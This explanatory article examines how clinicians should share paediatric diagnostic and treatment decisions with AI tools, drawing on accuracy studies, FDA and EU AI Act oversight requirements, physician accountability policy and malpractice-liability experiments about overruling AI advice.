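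| Per 1,000 patients | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she corrects | 15 | 120 |
| Right answers she spoils | 24 | 15 |
| Net effect of overrides | 9 more errors | 105 fewer errors |

Emanuel and colleagues' argument is therefore sound for tasks on which the AI is accurate enough. The evidence for it is stronger for some tasks than for others.

The evidence that AI alone outperforms doctors using AI is fairly strong for diagnosing adults from complete written cases, where several studies have found this result. But the gap in the Everett trial was only 2 to 5 points and not significant. Some comparisons with unaided doctors are also unfair. In one cited study, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

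The NOHARM study suggests the same for treatment plans, but its scoring may favour long lists. Most of the evidence on history-taking comes from simulated patients.

Insulin adjustment is the best example with real patients. In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The task is narrow, and frequent blood sugar readings can reveal mistakes. The trial compared the AI with standard care, not with doctors who could override it.

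None of these examples involves children. Sumant Ranji, a physician, points out in a reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that better scores do not guarantee better health, and gives the Kenyan trial of AI Consult as an example. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

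John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians currently "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Physicians can stay in the loop while AI leads on some tasks, provided somebody has measured which tasks it can lead.

### Four zones, and where a child's case belongs

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who questioned the Qazi trial's use of the term "automation bias", propose sorting clinical work into four zones:

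1. **Human-dominant:** the clinician leads.
2. **AI-dominant:** the AI leads.
3. **Hybrid review:** the clinician and the AI both assess the case.
4. **Disagreement resolution:** their answers differ, and somebody has to settle the matter.

The scheme avoids a single rule for all of medicine, but a hospital needs to know how accurate the AI and its clinicians are before it can place a task in a zone. For many paediatric tasks, it doesn't know the AI's accuracy. In the example above, which uses invented numbers, wrongly keeping the clinician in charge when the AI is very accurate adds 9 errors per 1,000 patients, while wrongly removing her when the AI is inaccurate adds 105. This difference illustrates why a task should not start in the AI-dominant zone when nobody has measured the AI's accuracy with children.

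The human-dominant zone isn't automatically safe either, because a family doctor who rarely sees newborns may be less accurate than the AI. Neither the doctor nor the AI should decide whether a feverish three-week-old needs hospital tests, because the rule is to send the baby for them. The software can apply that rule to the recorded age and temperature without a language model.

Most other paediatric decisions about diagnosis and treatment fit best under hybrid review, in which the clinician and the AI each record an answer before the clinician sees the AI's or the AI is given the clinician's. A disagreement about a dose could go to a pharmacist, and one about a diagnosis to a paediatrician. The records would also provide the missing figure for the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right about 90% of the time, roughly 140 newborn cases with known outcomes would be enough to estimate its accuracy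 to within 5 percentage points. A large children's hospital could collect these fairly quickly, but a doctor who sees one sick newborn a month would need more than 11 years.

The result might not apply elsewhere. RaDaR's top five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 84% of patients at Xijing Hospital in China, but for 48% at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore. The hospitals' patients and records differed in many ways, so the gap may not be due to age. Whatever the cause, the same model could reasonably belong in different zones at the two hospitals.

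## Rules, responsibility and liability

Hospitals choose which tasks to give a model, but regulators decide what its developer must show first, and courts decide who pays if a patient is harmed. Regulators in the United States and the European Union name automation bias as a danger. So far they have mostly asked developers to make human review possible, without asking for evidence that the review works.

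### When advice counts as a medical device

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it last revised on January 29, 2026. Exempt software must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
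- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises parents directly doesn't qualify. An assistant like Xiaoyi, which answers parents' questions in Chongqing, would count as a device in the United States, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk software.

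Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that time pressure worsens automation bias. One of its examples is software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts the clinician. A product that warned doctors about serious infections in newborns would therefore be a device. A search tool for general medical questions might be exempt, even if a doctor used it to make a decision about a newborn with a possible infection, because the exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do.

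*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by Cooley, a law firm that advises software companies, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That support is thin, but newer evidence backs the concern and suggests that time pressure is only part of the problem. Physicians in the Qazi trial had more than 12 minutes per case, but those given flawed advice still did much worse than those given good advice.

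According to Cooley, the FDA has also relaxed the expectation in its 2022 guidance that software offer more than one recommendation. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis less often when it stood alone than when it headed a list of five, so this change may not increase over-reliance. A bigger problem is that somebody has to judge whether the alternatives are plausible. If the software does this and has overlooked meningitis, it will present "viral infection" as the only reasonable answer.

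### What the FDA means by independent review

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- which users and patients the software is for;
- what information it needs, and of what quality;
- how it works, what data the developer used, and how it performed in clinical studies;
- what is missing or unexpected in the data on the patient at hand.

These are recommendations, and a developer may find another way to meet the legal condition.

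Some of this information would be especially useful in treating children, because a doctor could see that a developer had tested a tool only on adults, or that the software had calculated a dose without a recorded weight. The FDA suggests describing the data by relevant subgroups, such as disease, sex, ethnicity and collection site, but it doesn't ask for separate results by age. One example in the guidance is a program that diagnoses types of meningitis in children from spinal fluid. The FDA classes it as a device because it analyses a signal and gives a specific diagnosis, and the patients' age isn't part of its reasoning.

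The FDA asks for clinical studies and for known weaknesses in particular groups of patients, so a perfect score on MedQA would not meet these recommendations by itself. However, it sets no minimum accuracy or study size for exempt software, and it doesn't ask how often clinicians notice the software's mistakes. It says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product allows independent review. A developer could plant errors in such a test, but the guidance doesn't require it.

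The features that make advice reviewable can also make it more persuasive. The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* resisted wrong advice far less often when a citation supported it. A developer who adds citations to satisfy the FDA could therefore increase over-reliance. Ashoo points out that a language model generates its explanation just as it generates its answer, so a doctor who reviews the explanation may be checking a plausible account instead of the process that produced the advice.

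### The duty of human oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act deals with over-reliance more directly. Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, developers must supply high-risk AI in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, spot malfunctions and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. The Act generally treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment before sale.

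Knowing that software can be wrong is a weak safeguard against over-relying on it. Lyell's medical students and Qazi's physicians knew this, yet they still made many mistakes when the software's advice was bad. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's awareness duty because it falls on developers rather than the hospitals that use the software, is hard to enforce, and neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. A developer might comply by putting a warning in the user manual while the hospital gives each doctor two minutes to review the advice.

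Article 14 can be read more strictly, because it also says oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that oversight does this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check, including by testing empirically whether oversight works. A seeded-error trial would be one such test, but Article 14 does not mention such trials or set a rate at which clinicians must catch errors.

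A benchmark score would not satisfy the oversight duty, because it measures the model alone. It might help developers comply with Article 15 of the Act, which requires them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to consider, when managing risks, whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, but they could do this without a trial in a children's hospital.

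#### Why the duty does not apply yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements in July 2026. They will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, and to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, from December 2, 2027.

The rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, and developers do this often, so the exemption may not last long for most chatbots.

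The same law weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations that develop or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. Judging by the Qazi trial, even the stricter duty would have given limited protection against wrong advice.

The rules could change again before 2028. The AI Act's requirements currently apply to medical AI directly, according to Team-NB, the association of European bodies that assess medical devices. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would instead make the law on medical devices the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform on December 3, 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association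 of testing organisations with a commercial interest in independent checks, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk.

### International guidance and children

The World Health Organization published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which can work with images and other data as well as text. It warns that health workers may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or hand difficult choices to a model when they shouldn't. It recommends that governments require independent audits once a model has been released on a large scale, and that the auditors publish results broken down by characteristics such as age.

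These audits would go further than the American and European rules on review. They would cover what happens after release, so a developer couldn't satisfy them with a benchmark score. Results by age could expose a tool that works for adults but fails newborns. But the guidance is only advice to governments, and an audit would measure over-reliance only if auditors checked what clinicians did with wrong answers.

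Paediatric organisations could demand more than the general rules do. For example, they could set a testing standard that requires developers to report accuracy separately for newborns, infants, older children and adolescents, and to give the number of cases behind each figure. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 requires this. The American Academy of Pediatrics has agreed to let OpenEvidence use its recommendations and research as sources, but that agreement does not set a standard for testing.

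### Can physicians check what they answer for?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors. Its April 2024 policy, quoted by Ashoo, states that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. The federation accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says she must still interpret the output and justify her decision.

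There are good arguments for this position. The doctor chooses whether to use the tool, and she can examine the child and question the parents. She also doesn't always have to prove an answer wrong to avoid harm. If a chatbot suggests that a feverish three-week-old has a virus, she can follow the rule that every such baby needs hospital tests, and she doesn't have to read the chatbot's sources to do so. If she could shift the blame to the software, she would have less reason to take even that step.

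The objection is that the policy holds doctors responsible for errors they often can't detect. Ashoo supports it with three studies, which differ in what they show:

- **Detection.** The study of junior clinicians who missed most of GPT-4o's false statements is the most direct evidence, but it reveals little about senior doctors.
- **Reliance.** Ashoo takes the Qazi trial to show that training and access to ordinary medical resources made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't show that, because every participant had both.
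- **Support for the answers.** In a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what the models wrote. This shows how much there is to check, not how well doctors check it. A statement without support may also be true.

Ashoo concedes that this research doesn't prove that doctors can't check AI output. Some do it well in favourable conditions, as Spitzer's radiologists did when they could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the scan. The hardest answers to check are those that cite real studies accurately but combine them into a wrong conclusion. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how often doctors catch such errors.

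Both sides can therefore be partly right. The federation's policy determines who is accountable to a medical board, and a board has good reasons to want a named person to hold responsible. But the policy doesn't make that person able to find a mistake, and it doesn't require evidence that she can or any evidence about the model. A doctor who trusted a tool because of its perfect exam score would be just as responsible as one who had never looked at the score.

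### The legal cost of overruling AI

Doctors may also fear a lawsuit if they reject AI advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) reported on experiments with simulated malpractice cases. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the main study, published in NEJM AI in 2025.

Bernstein and colleagues recruited 1,334 American adults. According to 2 Minute Medicine, each read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan and was being sued by the patient or family, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a brain bleed and 682 about cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether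 participants were told the AI's error rate.

The results for the brain bleed, from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), were as follows when participants did not know the error rate:

| What the radiologist had | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI that also missed the bleed | 50% |
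| AI that found the bleed | 72.9% |

If the groups were of equal size, about 130 people read each version. With groups of that size, the 17-point difference between having no AI and overruling a correct one is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point difference between having no AI and having one that agreed could be. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

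The experiment supports a narrower claim than the Axios headline. The radiologist was wrong in every version, so participants judged doctors who had rejected a correct warning. The experiment did not test how they would judge a doctor who had followed wrong advice and harmed a patient. Participants also decided alone after reading a short description, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates.

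#### The incentive to follow a warning

A radiologist doesn't know in advance which warnings are correct, so the prospect of a lawsuit can influence all of her decisions. Suppose she rejects AI warnings for 1,000 patients, and 20 of those patients turn out to have bleeds. If all 20 families sue and juries decide as the participants did, she will lose about 15 cases, compared with about 11 if she had missed the same bleeds without AI. If she acts on every warning, she avoids those lawsuits, but 980 patients have follow-up tests they don't need. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about such defensive medicine, which adds to costs and patients' anxiety.

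Doctors have an incentive to follow AI when it raises an alarm, but not necessarily when it reassures. This could help the feverish three-week-old. A doctor would risk more by rejecting a chatbot's advice to send the baby for tests than by accepting it. If the chatbot wrongly suggested a virus, agreeing with it would not clearly protect the doctor, since half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when the AI had also missed the bleed. But most feverish children are much older than three weeks, and a doctor who acted on every alarm about them would order many needless blood tests.

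Doctors may be able to reduce the risk by changing how they work. Bernstein's team tested this in a second study, published in Nature Health in March 2026. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once, with the AI's result, or read it first without AI and then again with it (AJMC, 2026).

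Participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after the single reading, according to Penn State. This is a relative increase, such as from 50% to 75%. The patient suffered the same brain damage either way, so participants were rewarding the extra care itself. Still, this legal incentive matches the safety advice to form a judgement before seeing the model's answer. A second reading takes time, though, and hospitals buy AI partly to save time.

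#### Who else could pay

Bettelheim also cites a 2025 JAMA Health Forum article in which Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. Developers have less financial reason to prevent mistakes if they rarely pay for them.

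In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a developer is often better placed than a family doctor to find and fix an error that affects thousands of patients.

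The effect on over-reliance would depend on how legislators wrote the liability shield. If it protected doctors who followed wrong AI advice but not those who rejected correct advice, deferring to the AI would become the safest legal choice. Legislators could avoid this by protecting doctors who recorded their own assessment first, whether or not they then followed the AI.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate could help doctors who had good reasons to disagree with it. In Bernstein's first study, fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they knew the error rate, probably because they realised that some of the AI's warnings are false. In a case about a newborn, the jury would need the error rate for newborns. A figure based mostly on adults could make the AI look more reliable than it is for newborns, and so make the doctor who overruled it look careless.
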